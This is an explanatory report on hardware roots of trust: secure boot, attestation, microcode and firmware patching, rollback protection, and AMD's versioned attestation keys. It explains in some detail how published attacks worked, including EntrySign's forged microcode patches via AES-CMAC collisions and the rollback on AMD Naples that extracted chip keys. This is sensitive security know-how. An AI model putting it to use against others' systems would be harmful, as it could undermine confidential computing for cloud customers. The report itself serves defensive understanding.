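# Patching, revocation and recovery after a hardware root of trust is broken

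## What a hardware root of trust is and how it can break

A hardware root of trust consists of code and secret keys inside a chip, and every later security check depends on them. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *roots of trust*, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". Phones, game consoles, cars, servers and the accelerators that train and run AI models contain one. At start-up, it prevents the machine from running software that the manufacturer has not approved (secure boot). Afterwards, it signs statements that let a remote party check what the machine is running (attestation).

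When ordinary software has a flaw, a lower layer of the machine can check and install a corrected version. The root of trust has no lower layer to do this. Depending on which part failed, a break in it may still be easy to repair, or it may last as long as the chip.

### From power-on to a signed report

Most roots of trust are proprietary, so an open design is the easiest to follow. *Caliptra*, an open specification from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry consortium, describes a root of trust for datacentre chips, including CPUs and GPUs. Suppose an operator switches on a server with such a chip.

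The first code to run is the boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. It runs on its own small microcontroller, physically separate from the processor's main cores. A firmware image arrives from outside with a signature and the public keys for checking it. Anyone could attach their own keys, so the boot ROM computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the supplied keys and compares it with a hash stored in the chip's fuses. Fuses are bits that hold keys, settings or version counters and can't be reset once programmed. Another group of fuses shows whether the manufacturer has withdrawn the key used to check the signature. If the hashes match and the key has not been withdrawn, the boot ROM verifies the signature.

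The chip also checks each image's security version number (SVN), which rises with each security-relevant update. A counter in the fuses holds the lowest SVN the chip accepts, and an image with a lower one does not boot even if its signature is valid. Without this check, an attacker could perform a rollback, reinstalling an older, correctly signed version with a known vulnerability.

From here, each stage checks the next. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes four layers in AMD's "Milan" generation of EPYC server chips: the boot ROM, a bootloader, the firmware that isolates customers' virtual machines, and the main processor's microcode. Microcode consists of low-level instructions inside a processor, and the manufacturer can replace part of it with signed updates. The boot ROM is fixed at manufacture, while each of the other layers has its own SVN between 0 and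 255. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, microcode and firmware that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

A chain of secrets runs alongside the chain of signatures. Each chip has a root secret, a value unique to it from which its other keys descend. Caliptra keeps this value in the fuses in encrypted form. The hardware decrypts it when the power comes on, derives the chip's identity key from it and erases the working copy. Each later stage then receives a secret of roughly this form:

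next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next firmware)

HMAC is a one-way function, so a stage that holds its own secret cannot derive the previous stage's secret from it. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) note in *Mjolnir*, a study of bugs in root-of-trust code, that modified firmware ends up with different keys because the firmware's hash is an input.

One of these derived keys, the attestation key, signs the report. The verifier, the remote party that decides whether to trust the device, first sends a random number. The chip includes that number in the signed report so that nobody can replay an old one, along with the hashes and version numbers of the software it has loaded. On an AMD server, the verifier then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to AMD's root key. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement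 in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip's fuses during manufacture, and a key derived from the chip's built-in identities signs its reports. Nvidia documents little of this, so the researchers had to infer much of it from patents and intercepted traffic.

The two chains fail in different ways. Secure boot needs no secret inside the chip. The hash in the fuses could be public, and the check would still work as long as nobody alters the hash or bypasses the check. Attestation depends entirely on keeping a key secret. Costan and Devadas point out in *Intel SGX Explained*, an analysis of Intel's system for running private computations on other people's computers, that the manufacturer certifies that only the trusted hardware has the attestation key. Once someone else has the key, the certificate is false, and patching the chip can't make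 it true again.

### Permanence, and its price

The boot code, the key hash and the fuse that switches secure boot on are made permanent because an attacker who can rewrite any of them can run any code at all, as MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues security weaknesses, explains in its entry *CWE-1326*. In a second entry, *TID-220*, MITRE notes that the same permanence makes it impossible to patch flawed boot code or replace compromised keys, so operators may have to withdraw devices and buy new ones.

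The first entry also recommends that boot ROMs support authenticated updates in the field. This is sensible, but the code that checks the updates then has to be permanent and free of bugs instead.

Fuses are the usual compromise because they can change after manufacture, but only in one direction. A Caliptra chip can retire a compromised signing key and move to the next. Its rollback counters must be able to count to at least 64, and it has two 16-byte slots into which an owner can burn fresh random bits. The keys, counter values and slots can all run out, and the CHIPS Alliance expects manufacturers to advance the counters sparingly.

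### Five kinds of break

What a repair must do depends on what the attacker has after the attack. The names in the table's first column keep the same meaning throughout the report.

| Kind of break | What the attacker can do | What a repair must change |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in updatable code | Subvert firmware or microcode, and perhaps read the keys it handles | The code, plus any key the flawed version could reach |
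| Bug in the boot ROM | Get past secure boot on every chip with the same ROM | The silicon, unless the designers left a way to patch it |
| One device's attestation key leaked | Sign false reports in that device's name, from any computer | The list of keys that verifiers accept, and the device's key |
| Root secret leaked | Derive every key that depends on that secret alone, including keys for future firmware | The secret itself, if the chip has room for another |
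| Manufacturer's signing key or algorithm broken | Sign firmware that chips accept, or vouch for devices that do not exist | The keys that chips accept, or the root certificate that verifiers accept |

Bugs in updatable code look plentiful, even in open-source projects. MacDonald and colleagues gave teams of AI agents the code and threat models of three such root-of-trust projects, and the agents found 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs that the projects' maintainers confirmed. Of these, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which an update can replace. The 64 include missing safeguards that matter only to an attacker who already has another foothold, so not all of them are working attacks. MacDonald and colleagues also stress that flaws in the boot ROM or circuit design persist in every deployed device, and conclude that developers must find them before release.

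A broken algorithm seems the least likely entry in the table. According to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security modules in car chips, practical compromises tend to come from weak boundaries between components and rarely from broken cryptography. Designers still hedge against it. Caliptra's certificates, for example, carry two signatures, one using a conventional elliptic-curve algorithm and one using an algorithm meant to withstand quantum computers.

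One kind of break can lead to another. With only software access, Shen and Qin exploited a flaw in how the Milan boot ROM handled encrypted firmware, ran their own code on the chip's security processor, and extracted the root secret. An attacker with that secret can sign a report listing any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet written. A manufacturer that treated this as a firmware problem and shipped a patch would not stop an attacker from forging these reports.

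The number of devices affected matters as much as the kind of break. A root secret is supposed to be unique to its chip, so that someone who extracts it can impersonate only that device, but manufacturers sometimes reuse the same secret across devices. MITRE cites a line of Siemens industrial controllers that all held the same cryptographic material, so researchers who opened one could produce altered firmware that the others would accept.

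### Correct behaviour and grounds for belief

Repair can mean making the device behave correctly again, or giving a distant verifier grounds to believe that it does. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's reference architecture for attestation, draws a more general distinction between trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, and trust, which is a choice somebody else makes about it.

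The first goal is well studied. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) describes how a platform should protect its firmware, detect unauthorised changes and recover from them. A server meets this goal once it has erased the attacker's code and booted a clean image.

A patched machine may still be unable to prove that it is patched. AMD's chips before Milan signed their reports with one fixed key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit it, extract the key, and from then on sign reports listing any version a verifier wanted. If the machine's owner later installed every patch, the machine would behave correctly, but its genuine reports would look exactly like forged ones. Shen and Qin note that firmware updates could not fix this because the key could not change. In Milan, AMD addressed the problem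 by deriving the signing key from the firmware version as well as the root secret.

A correct report of the current firmware version doesn't show which versions ran before it. Caliptra can replace its firmware without a restart, so a chip might go from version A to version B, which has a known vulnerability, and then to a sound version C. A verifier that received only the current version could not detect that B had run, and B could have tampered with measurements that other components had stored in memory. Caliptra therefore also keeps a cumulative hash of everything it has loaded since power-on. Version B could add to this hash but could not rewrite it, so a verifier can compare the hash with a log and reject any machine that ran B.

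### What recovery at a distance requires

In TCB recovery, a manufacturer patches the TCB and outsiders can then verify that a given machine runs the patched version. This seems paradoxical because the outsider has to rely on a device whose secrets may already have leaked. Secure messaging has the same problem. Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt showed in *On post-compromise security* (2016) that useful guarantees are still possible with a party whose secrets have leaked, but only under certain conditions. For chips, TCB recovery seems to require four conditions.

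A patch can fix a flaw only if it can change the flawed code. This is usually possible for firmware and microcode, but usually not for boot ROMs. After researchers found a boot ROM bug in the Nintendo Switch's chip, for instance, only newly manufactured consoles received the fix.

The repaired device also needs a key that the attacker cannot derive. In *T-Edge* (2024), a design for trusted computing on small networked devices, this depends on the root secret. While that secret is safe, loading new firmware automatically produces new attestation keys. If it leaks, replacing it is infeasible when it is stored in fuses with no spares, but the operator can erase and rewrite it, possibly remotely, when it is stored in battery-backed memory.

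Caliptra's two slots for random bits serve the same purpose. The chip's factory identity cannot be renewed, but a buyer can burn in fresh random bits on delivery, and the chip then derives a new identity from those bits and the old secret. A thief who copied the factory secret in the supply chain cannot compute the new identity. However, the chip can authenticate the new identity only with the old one, which the thief also holds, so the thief could submit a false new identity. The CHIPS Alliance tells owners to assume this and to register new chips through a process that a remote impostor cannot enter, which in practice means having the chip in hand. A new key gives little protection unless someone ties it to the right device without relying on the leaked secret.

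Next, verifiers must reject the old state. This is a policy decision made outside the chip. Someone has to publish which versions and keys should no longer be trusted, and every verifier has to act on it. Support for this is sometimes limited. Caliptra, for example, has no general service for revoking the identities that owners create, so owners must keep their own list of accepted devices or revoke a certificate higher up the chain.

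Finally, the holder of the device has to lose something by not updating. In Birkholz and colleagues' scheme, the party relying on a device distrusts it by default, and a machine that fails attestation may lose access to data or go out of service. A cloud provider whose servers fail attestation would lose the customers who check. If a machine works just as well without anyone's approval, its owner has no such reason to update, and the first three conditions achieve little.

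### The owner who wants the repair, and the owner who is the attacker

Most of these mechanisms assume that the owner cooperates with the manufacturer. Such an owner installs the patch promptly, keeps strangers away from the hardware, and can say which chips are genuine because they are on site. Birkholz and colleagues suggest having these owners vouch for their own devices, reasoning that a device on the owner's premises deserves more trust than an identical one in someone else's hands.

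Attestation is also used when the device's owner is not trusted. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many uses the owner must be unable to extract the keys, since anyone who has them can forge reports. Costan and Devadas describe the general problem as running software on a computer that an untrusted party owns and maintains. Commercial designs address this problem with a large exception for physical attacks. AMD's threat model for confidential computing treats the server operator's software as hostile but generally leaves out physical attacks. Nvidia's excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the wiring inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip.

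That exception is reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to protect. It is much less reasonable when the owner is determined, has unlimited time alone with the hardware, and can ruin some chips while learning to open the rest. The CHIPS Alliance concedes that a physical adversary "can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities", wherever the designers put them. A hostile owner can refuse the patch, restore an old image where the fuses allow it, or attack the new key as they attacked the old one. Of the four conditions, only the verifier's policy and the consequences of failing it are outside this owner's control.

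Hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions in an AI chip that report or limit its use for governance purposes, may have to work against this second kind of owner. If a reporting function is broken, a verifier outside the chip can still stop accepting its reports. But a limit can operate entirely inside the chip. In the original version of Intel's SGX, for example, a feature called launch control let owners start a protected program only if a third party, at that time Intel, approved it. An owner who defeats such a limit no longer needs anyone else's cooperation, unless the chip depends on something from outside that others can withhold.

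## Microcode and firmware patches, and stopping a return to old versions

A bug in updatable code is the cheapest break to repair, because the manufacturer can send new code to chips it has already sold. Processor makers lacked this option until the mid-1990s. In 1994 a division bug in Intel's Pentium showed that a processor could need correcting after sale. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the bug pushed manufacturers towards microcode updates. Intel has supported them since 1995 and AMD since 1999.

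The mechanism that installs microcode and firmware patches is also part of the trusted computing base (TCB). An attacker who gets past its checks can install their own code, and one who can restore an old version can undo the repair.

### How a processor takes a microcode update

Programs use a published set of instructions, which the processor translates into simpler internal operations. Circuits translate the common instructions directly, but for rare or complicated ones, the processor looks up a short microcode program in a read-only memory on the chip. Koppe and colleagues used an electron microscope to photograph this memory in an AMD processor. The position of metal contacts encodes each bit, so nobody can rewrite the memory after manufacture.

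A microcode update leaves the original microcode in read-only memory and overrides parts of it. The processor has a small writable patch memory and a few redirect points, each holding one address in the read-only memory. When execution reaches that address, it continues in the patch memory. A typical patch inspects the instruction's inputs, makes a correction and jumps back to the original microcode. It can't return to the address that triggered the redirect, because that would send execution back into the patch. It has to skip a step that doesn't matter or do the rest of the instruction's work itself.

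Manufacturers keep the checking procedure confidential. Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, in *CustomProcessingUnit*, reconstructed it for Goldmont, a family of low-power Intel processors. The BIOS (the motherboard firmware that starts the machine) or the operating system puts the update package in memory and gives the processor its address. The processor then does the following:

1. It copies the package into a protected area, apparently part of the core's own cache, where other cores can't alter it.
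2. It checks that the package matches this processor model and that its SVN is not lower than that of the update already loaded.
3. It hashes the public key supplied in the package and compares the result with a hash in its own microcode.
4. It decrypts the patch and checks the signature, which covers the patch and its description.
5. It writes the patch memory and the redirect points.

The processor checks the key in the same way that the boot ROM checks a key against a hash in the fuses. Because the signature also covers the description, an attacker can't put a higher SVN on an old package. Borrello and colleagues looked for ways around the procedure and could read fragments of decrypted microcode, but they did not get the processor to accept a patch of their own.

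The patch memory loses its contents at every reset, so the chip always starts up with its factory microcode. The BIOS usually loads a patch early in start-up, and the operating system may load a newer one later. An ordinary operating system update can therefore deliver a fix, and no patch can damage the original microcode. But whoever controls the BIOS and the operating system also chooses which patch the chip gets, if any.

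### How much a patch can change

Kollenda, Koppe and colleagues (2018), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses*, measured the patch memory of AMD's K8, a processor design from 2003. Microcode comes in groups of three operations, or triads, and K8 had room for 32 triads of patches. Together with the figures for Goldmont, this gives some idea of the scale:

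| Processor | Original microcode | Patch memory | Redirect points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD K8 | 3,840 triads | 32 triads | 8 | Kollenda and colleagues; Koppe and colleagues |
| Intel Goldmont | 7,936 triads | 128 triads | 64 | Borrello and colleagues |

A patch can hold less than 1% as much code as the original microcode on K8, and about 1.6% as much on Goldmont. Writable memory takes up much more chip area than read-only memory. On K8, the 32 patch triads take up about as much space as 256 triads of read-only memory. Newer server processors may well have more room, but figures exist only for the few designs that researchers have reverse-engineered.

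Even within these limits, a patch can add a check to a faulty instruction, turn off a defective feature or add a new one. Intel used microcode to counter Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks from 2018 that read secrets through side effects of processors executing instructions ahead of time. Kollenda and colleagues built a secure update mechanism in microcode for K8, a chip AMD sold without any cryptographic check on its patches, so a patch can in principle repair the way a processor checks patches.

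Microcode updates cannot fix every flaw. Koppe and colleagues could intercept only the complicated instructions that go through microcode, and they were unsure whether any mechanism existed for intercepting the common ones that circuits translate directly. If the fault is in a circuit, a patch may only be able to disable whatever uses it. Extra checks also slow the processor down, and some published updates have caused incorrect behaviour. In AMD's K7, the company's first processor to support updates, the update mechanism was defective. Manufacturers may also choose not to issue a patch. Kollenda and colleagues note that older processors never received the Spectre and Meltdown fixes.

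Firmware updates for a security processor are less constrained than microcode patches. The firmware is stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard, usually within the BIOS image, and an update can replace all of it.

### EntrySign: a flaw in the signature check

AMD began protecting its microcode updates with strong cryptography in 2011. In September 2024, Google security researchers told AMD that they could bypass this protection on its Zen processors, which include its current server and desktop chips. They named the flaw EntrySign.

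A digital signature normally covers a short hash of the message, which the signer computes first. This is safe only if nobody can find a second message with the same hash. AMD computed its hash with AES-CMAC, which is a message authentication code. Such codes serve a different purpose. Two parties who share a secret key use one to detect tampering by outsiders who don't have the key. Leaving out some details at the end, CMAC works through the message one block at a time:

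new state = AES(key, previous state XOR next block)

AES is a cipher, so anyone with the key can run it in reverse. They can change the message, see how the state has changed, and choose a later block that returns the state to its original value, so that two different messages give the same final result. A proper hash function has no key and can't be reversed this way.

The key also could not stay secret. According to Google's technical account, relayed by Solar Designer (2025) in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, every Zen processor needs the same key to check AMD's patches. Anyone who extracts it from one chip, perhaps with an electron microscope or by measuring power use, can attack all the others. The Google team obtained the key from an old Zen 1 processor and noticed that it was the example key in NIST's publication on CMAC. AMD kept using it until at least Zen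 4.

Using the example key was probably not the main mistake, although it attracted a lot of ridicule. A random key would have protected the chips only until somebody extracted it, and the Google team seems to have had the key in hand before recognising it. A reply on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2025) suggested that the designers had not realised that keeping the key secret mattered, in which case a standard, well-tested key was a sensible choice.

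With the key, the team could produce new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and patches that matched a signature AMD had issued for something else. This had much the same effect as a leak of AMD's private signing key, although that key never leaked. To demonstrate the attack, they published a patch that makes the processor's random number instruction always return 4. The patch also marks the number as invalid, so correctly written software would ignore it.

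Loading such a patch requires administrator rights on the machine, outside any virtual machine. On an ordinary computer, an attacker with those rights already controls nearly everything. But confidential computing is meant to prevent even the cloud provider's administrators from reading customers' data, and EntrySign defeated that protection. Google had its own interest in the flaw because, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*, it relies on AMD's protected virtual machines to synchronise users' passkeys between devices.

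Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix in confidence on 17 December. On 21 January 2025, Ormandy (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, pointed out that the motherboard maker Asus had published the patch. Ormandy, who had helped find the flaw, had not seen the patch before. Asus removed the mention of it from its website within a day or so. AMD and Google announced the flaw together on 3 February, 131 days after the report, and Google held back the details until 5 March to give operators time to update.

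The first announcement covered Zen 1 to Zen 4. AMD added Zen 5 on 7 April 2025, so its bulletin now lists every generation of EPYC server processor from Naples to Turin. The consumer versions of Zen 5 also have the flaw (Tom's Hardware, *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*).

### Using the flawed loader to repair itself

AMD's fix is a microcode patch that changes how the processor checks microcode patches, replacing CMAC with a secure hash function. The old loader has to install this patch, and it can, because its only flaw is that it accepts forged patches as well as genuine ones. The checking routine also seems to be microcode, as Koppe and colleagues had assumed for earlier AMD chips, so a patch can override it.

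If the operating system delivered the fix, an attacker with administrator rights could load a forged patch first. AMD therefore paired the microcode with an update for the security processor, which starts before the main cores and makes sure the new checking routine is in place before they can try to load anything. The security processor's firmware is part of the BIOS image, so the full fix needs a BIOS update.

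Early coverage was less clear about this. heise online wrote that operating systems could distribute the microcode and that only attestation needed a new BIOS. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), written a year later for administrators, states that operating system updates alone can't fully resolve the flaw. Part of the confusion arises because EntrySign has two entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, one for the signature check and one for the flaw's effect on confidential computing. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* (2025) explains that an operating system package can close the second entry, but that package only updates the firmware that lets a repaired machine prove its state. Debian's *CVE-2024-36347* lists the signature check problem as one that Debian's microcode package can't fix.

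Motherboard makers distribute BIOS updates to users, and each model needs its own. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) has 38 entries, each listing an affected board or group of boards and the BIOS version that contains the fix. AMD had released its part of the fix for most server processors by mid-December 2024, but its target dates were April 2025 for Turin and May 2025 for one embedded line.

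A machine that misses the BIOS update also can't get later microcode fixes from the operating system. AMD's newer microcode uses a new signature format, which the old loader can't verify. Ubuntu warns that an older Linux kernel that tries to load such a patch may leave the machine with the microcode from its outdated BIOS, without any of the fixes issued since. To avoid this, AMD designated a final version compatible with the old loader, from its release of 27 October 2025, and newer kernels select it when they find an unpatched BIOS. The machine then keeps its existing fixes, but the operating system can't supply microcode for flaws found later. Ubuntu lists 13 changes to the Linux kernel to handle this, over six releases, and several of them correct earlier ones.

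As a stop-gap, the kernel developers also changed Linux to load a microcode patch for these processors only if the patch's hash is on a list built into the kernel. This helps a company whose machines run an approved kernel, but an owner who wants to load forged microcode can run a different kernel.

The flawed loader remains in the read-only memory of every affected chip, and at each start the chip runs it until the new BIOS corrects it, so restoring the old BIOS might restore the flaw. In a January 2025 exchange that Solar Designer quoted two weeks later, another member of the mailing list asked Ormandy whether a downgrade could defeat the fix, and Ormandy replied that he wasn't sure yet. For cloud customers, AMD says that a protected virtual machine can check through attestation whether the fix is active. Customers can then refuse a machine without the fix, but attestation doesn't force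 the owner to update.

Some owners prefer not to patch their machines. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, a talk about tools for writing custom microcode, Kollenda notes that researchers can keep using unpatched systems for their analysis. This use is harmless and probably valuable, but a hostile owner can keep a machine unpatched in the same way.

### When a valid signature is the problem

*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed how much damage a rollback could do on Naples, AMD's first generation of EPYC processors.

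The researchers attached a logic analyser to the motherboard's flash chip and watched the order in which the security processor read its firmware. The boot ROM first loaded AMD's public key and a small operating system, which then loaded the firmware that manages encrypted virtual machines. When they altered the key, start-up stopped. When they altered the operating system, the boot ROM tried a second copy elsewhere in the flash, and when they altered that too, the machine reset.

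The checks up to this point worked, but early releases of the small operating system had a bug in how they verified the next component, which let the researchers run their own code. AMD had already fixed this in newer releases, but the old ones still had valid signatures and the boot ROM did not compare version numbers, so anyone who could install a BIOS image could put an old release back. On some boards this was possible remotely, because the board maker either did not check signatures on BIOS images or let users turn the check off.

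Buhren and colleagues ran the old release on three EPYC processors and extracted the private keys that identified those processors. They confirmed the result by producing signatures that matched AMD's certificates.

These keys also put customers at risk on machines that nobody had rolled back. Cloud providers routinely move virtual machines between hosts, and the sending host encrypts the data for any destination that has a key certified by AMD. An attacker such as an administrator could extract one key from any Naples processor that still accepted the old firmware, pose as the destination and decrypt all the data, even if the sending host was fully patched.

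The design already let customers specify the lowest version of the firmware interface they would accept. However, the firmware on the server enforced this minimum, so an attacker who had modified the firmware could report any version.

AMD told the researchers that it could not update the boot ROM. It could instead change a fuse setting so that the boot ROM would require firmware signed with a different key, which would stop all the old releases from working at once. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five board makers and found no sign that AMD had done this, although other researchers had reported bugs in mid-2018. The benefit would have been limited, because attestation keys that attackers had already extracted would have stayed valid and customers could not verify which firmware signing key a server used.

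### Version counters, new keys and ban lists

A device can refuse old firmware only if it records which versions it has run, in a place that an attacker can't rewrite. A Goldmont processor compares each new microcode patch with the one already loaded, which stops anyone from replacing a patch with an older one while the machine is on. But the patch memory is empty after a reset, so if an owner installs an old BIOS and restarts, the comparison appears to begin again from whatever patch that BIOS loads.

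Fuse counters solve this problem because fuses keep their state without power. But a burned fuse can't be cleared, and an ordinary binary counter has to clear bits as it goes up (from 011 to 100, for example). The simplest alternative is to burn one more fuse for each step, so counting to 64 takes 64 fuses. A 64-step counter would last five years and four months if a manufacturer used one step for every monthly release, or 32 years at two steps a year.

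Manufacturers advance the anti-rollback counter sparingly because it has a limited number of steps. Several releases therefore share the same security version number (SVN), and an attacker can roll a device back from one to another. Once the counter is full, manufacturers can block old firmware only by changing the signing key, which requires a spare key on the chip.

The larger risk is that the device stops working. Suppose a Naples-style machine keeps two copies of its firmware in flash, and an update replaces the first copy and then advances the counter or changes the key. The second copy is now too old to start, but nobody notices until the first copy becomes corrupted. The machine is then bricked, meaning it has no firmware it can start. A serious fault in the new release causes a similar problem, because the owner can't go back to the version that worked.

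A careful manufacturer would update every copy and check that the new release starts reliably before burning the fuse that blocks older versions. Until then, both the owner and an attacker can still run the old version. This delay may last weeks or months across a large fleet.

A chip's fuse counter advances only when something on that chip burns the fuse, usually the new firmware or a management tool. A chip that has never run the new firmware therefore has no record of it. Fuse counters protect owners who have updated from someone who later tries to undo the update, but they do much less for owners who never update.

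Personal computers need another approach, because a PC has to start bootloaders from many suppliers, each with its own version numbers. Secure Boot relies on a list of banned bootloaders and signing certificates, stored in the motherboard's flash memory. Operating system updates add to the list, and the BIOS refuses to start any bootloader that is listed or signed with a listed certificate. The list can block one bad bootloader without affecting the rest, and adding to it uses up no fuses.

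The revocation list has limited space. In 2020, the entries added in response to BootHole, a single flaw in a popular Linux bootloader, took up about a third of the space PCs typically had for it. Old installation discs and rescue drives may stop working after an update, and a computer that receives the ban before the replacement bootloader no longer boots. The list is stored in rewritable memory, so someone who can reprogram the flash chip can restore an earlier version.

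| Remedy | What it blocks | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the loaded version | Downgrades while the machine is on | Almost none | Downgrades across a restart |
| Fuse counter | Every release below a set number | A finite number of steps, and no way back from a bad release | Chips that never ran the new release |
| New firmware signing key | Everything signed with the old key | New signatures for all firmware, and few spare keys | Chips that nobody has switched to the new key |
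| Ban list in flash | Named bootloaders or certificates | Limited space, and old recovery media stop working | Owners who can rewrite the flash |

### Protect, detect and recover

A device can be patched only if it can still start and install the patch, and an attacker who has already changed the firmware may have prevented that. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which NIST published in final form in May 2018, addresses this problem through protection, detection and recovery, covering a device's important settings as well as its firmware.

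NIST's earlier guidance concentrated on protecting the BIOS. Regenscheid extends the scope to the whole machine, including network cards, graphics processors, disk drives, power supplies and fans, since any of these may contain a small processor with its own firmware. He is particularly concerned about attacks that permanently damage a system. This breadth makes the scheme hard to apply. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* points out that the parts often come from different manufacturers, and that a disk controller may need a root of trust and a recovery path separate from the main processor's.

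Recovery usually relies on a spare copy of the firmware, stored separately from the main one. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* says this may be a full copy or a reduced version that can do little more than fetch an update. Microchip recommends that only authorised staff be able to start recovery, which is sensible because recovery can become a form of rollback. If the spare copy is an old release with a known bug, an attacker may only need to damage the main copy to make the device start the vulnerable one. A version counter would block the old release, but the device might then not start at all.

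All three functions depend on code that the attacker hasn't compromised. According to *Signed Recovery*, part of a guide to securing PC firmware, a typical PC's flash chip stores both the code that verifies a recovery image and the list of signatures it accepts. An attacker who can write to the flash could change both, unless something earlier in the start-up sequence checks them. These checks begin with the boot ROM, which nothing else checks.

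A flaw in the signature check can keep a device from detecting bad firmware, because detection normally relies on verifying a signature. The old release that Buhren and colleagues reinstalled had a genuine AMD signature, and a forged EntrySign patch also passes the check. In both cases, the device would detect nothing wrong and would not start a recovery.

A technician can still repair such a device by attaching a programming tool to the flash chip and writing a clean image, without running any of the device's own code. The same kind of tool can also install old firmware, as Buhren and colleagues mention. This repair requires physical access to each machine, which is slow for a datacentre with thousands of servers. It changes only the contents of the flash, not the boot ROM, the fuses or any keys that the attacker has already copied.

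## Attestation keys tied to the patch level

Installing clean firmware doesn't make an attestation key secret again once an attacker has copied it. AMD and Intel therefore make the signing key depend on the patch level. After a security update, a machine gets a new key that the old firmware could not compute, and the manufacturer certifies that key only for the new version.

### Why a signed version number proves nothing

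If the attestation key stays the same across firmware versions, as on AMD's server processors before Milan, someone who steals it can sign a report claiming any version. Suppose version 3 has a serious bug that exposes the key, and version 4 fixes it. A correctly signed report listing version 4 may come from version 4 or from someone who took the key from version 3.

To prove that the device is running version 4, the report needs a signature that only version 4 could have made, so version 4 must have a secret that version 3 never had. Including the verifier's random number isn't enough, because it only shows that the signer had the key at that moment. The boot ROM, which runs before either version, can read the version number from the signed firmware image and provide the secret for that version.

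AMD linked the keys in a chain so that new firmware could also compute the keys of older versions. The simplest method, hashing the root secret together with the version number, would have given every version an unrelated key.

### The hash chain

Let s be the chip's root secret, N the highest version number that the design allows, and H a hash function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Firmware version v receives

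K_v = H^(N−v)(s)

The boot ROM applies H to the root secret N − v times and passes the result, K_v, to the firmware. The firmware can hash K_v once to get K_(v−1), again to get K_(v−2), and so on down to K_0. To get K_(v+1), it would have to reverse H.

The chain has to start from the highest version, N. If it started from version 0 and worked upwards, every old version could compute the keys of all later versions. The manufacturer therefore has to fix N before making the chip.

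Suppose N = 8. The keys then form this chain, where each arrow is one application of H:

s = K_8 → K_7 → K_6 → K_5 → K_4 → K_3 → K_2 → K_1 → K_0

Version 3 receives K_3, which is the root secret hashed five times. An attacker who exploits a bug in version 3 and copies K_3 can hash it repeatedly to compute K_2, K_1 and K_0, and so can sign reports for versions 0 to 3.

The manufacturer then releases version 4 and the owner installs it. At the next start, the boot ROM hashes the root secret only four times and outputs K_4. If H has a 256-bit output, finding K_4 from K_3 would take the attacker about 2^256 guesses.

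The attacker can write "version 4" in a report and sign it with K_3, but the signature won't match the public key that the manufacturer certified for version 4. If the report lists version 3, the signature is valid, but the verifier rejects the report as too old. Reinstalling version 3 doesn't help the attacker, because the boot ROM provides K_3 again.

The chain doesn't prevent a rollback, but a machine that has gone back to version 3 can't pass as one running version 4. The chain also works against an owner who never updates because, unlike a fuse counter, it doesn't depend on the chip having run the new release. A chip without version 4 never gets K_4, so the verifier can tell that it isn't running that version.

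This repair depends on two assumptions:

1. **The root secret s has never leaked.** Anyone who has it can compute every key in the chain.
2. **Verifiers demand version 4 or higher.** K_3 is still a genuine key with a genuine certificate, and only the verifier's policy makes it useless.

On the first assumption, Shen and Qin explain that later boot stages on AMD's older chips could reach the fixed key, which made it easy to steal. On Milan, only the boot ROM is supposed to handle the root secret, s. Before it starts the next stage, it locks s and erases the chain values for versions newer than the one it is about to run. This protection failed, and raising the version number cannot repair a leak of s. The boot ROM must also use the correct version number. An attacker who could make it accept a false version number of 7 would receive K_7 without seeing s.

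The second assumption is easy to overlook because it seems that old keys should expire. AMD calls the signing key that the chain produces the versioned chip endorsement key, or VCEK. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), a VCEK certificate lasts seven years. AMD makes a new certificate for each request instead of storing them. It uses the version numbers in the request and treats a missing number as zero. The owner of K_3 can therefore get a new certificate for version 3 long after version 4 comes out.

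### Several version numbers in one key

A real processor has several version numbers. AMD's certificates for Milan and its successor Genoa list four, for the security processor's bootloader, its operating system, the firmware that isolates virtual machines, and the microcode. The later Turin generation has a fifth. Milan's version numbers can range from 0 to 255, but AMD's certificate service accepts values above 127 only for microcode. If each number rose by one a month, the microcode number would take more than 21 years to reach its limit and the others under 11.

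Each component has its own chain, and the result of one chain is the starting secret for the next. If the chains were simply joined end to end, different combinations of versions could produce the same key. With N = 8 again, and just a bootloader and one piece of firmware, bootloader 3 with firmware 6 would need 5 + 2 = 7 hashes, and bootloader 4 with firmware 5 would also need 4 + 3 = 7. Somebody who broke into bootloader 3 could then sign reports as bootloader 4. AMD prevents this by adding one extra hash at the end of each chain, with a string of zeros in front of its input, so that the value passed on isn't itself a link in the chain. The extra hash also means that even the highest version never receives s itself, whereas in the simplified formula it would.

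When the patch level covers several components, a rule such as "version 4 or higher" has to be replaced by a minimum version for each component. The verifier has to check every version because a machine with a new bootloader and old microcode is neither newer nor older overall than one with an old bootloader and new microcode.
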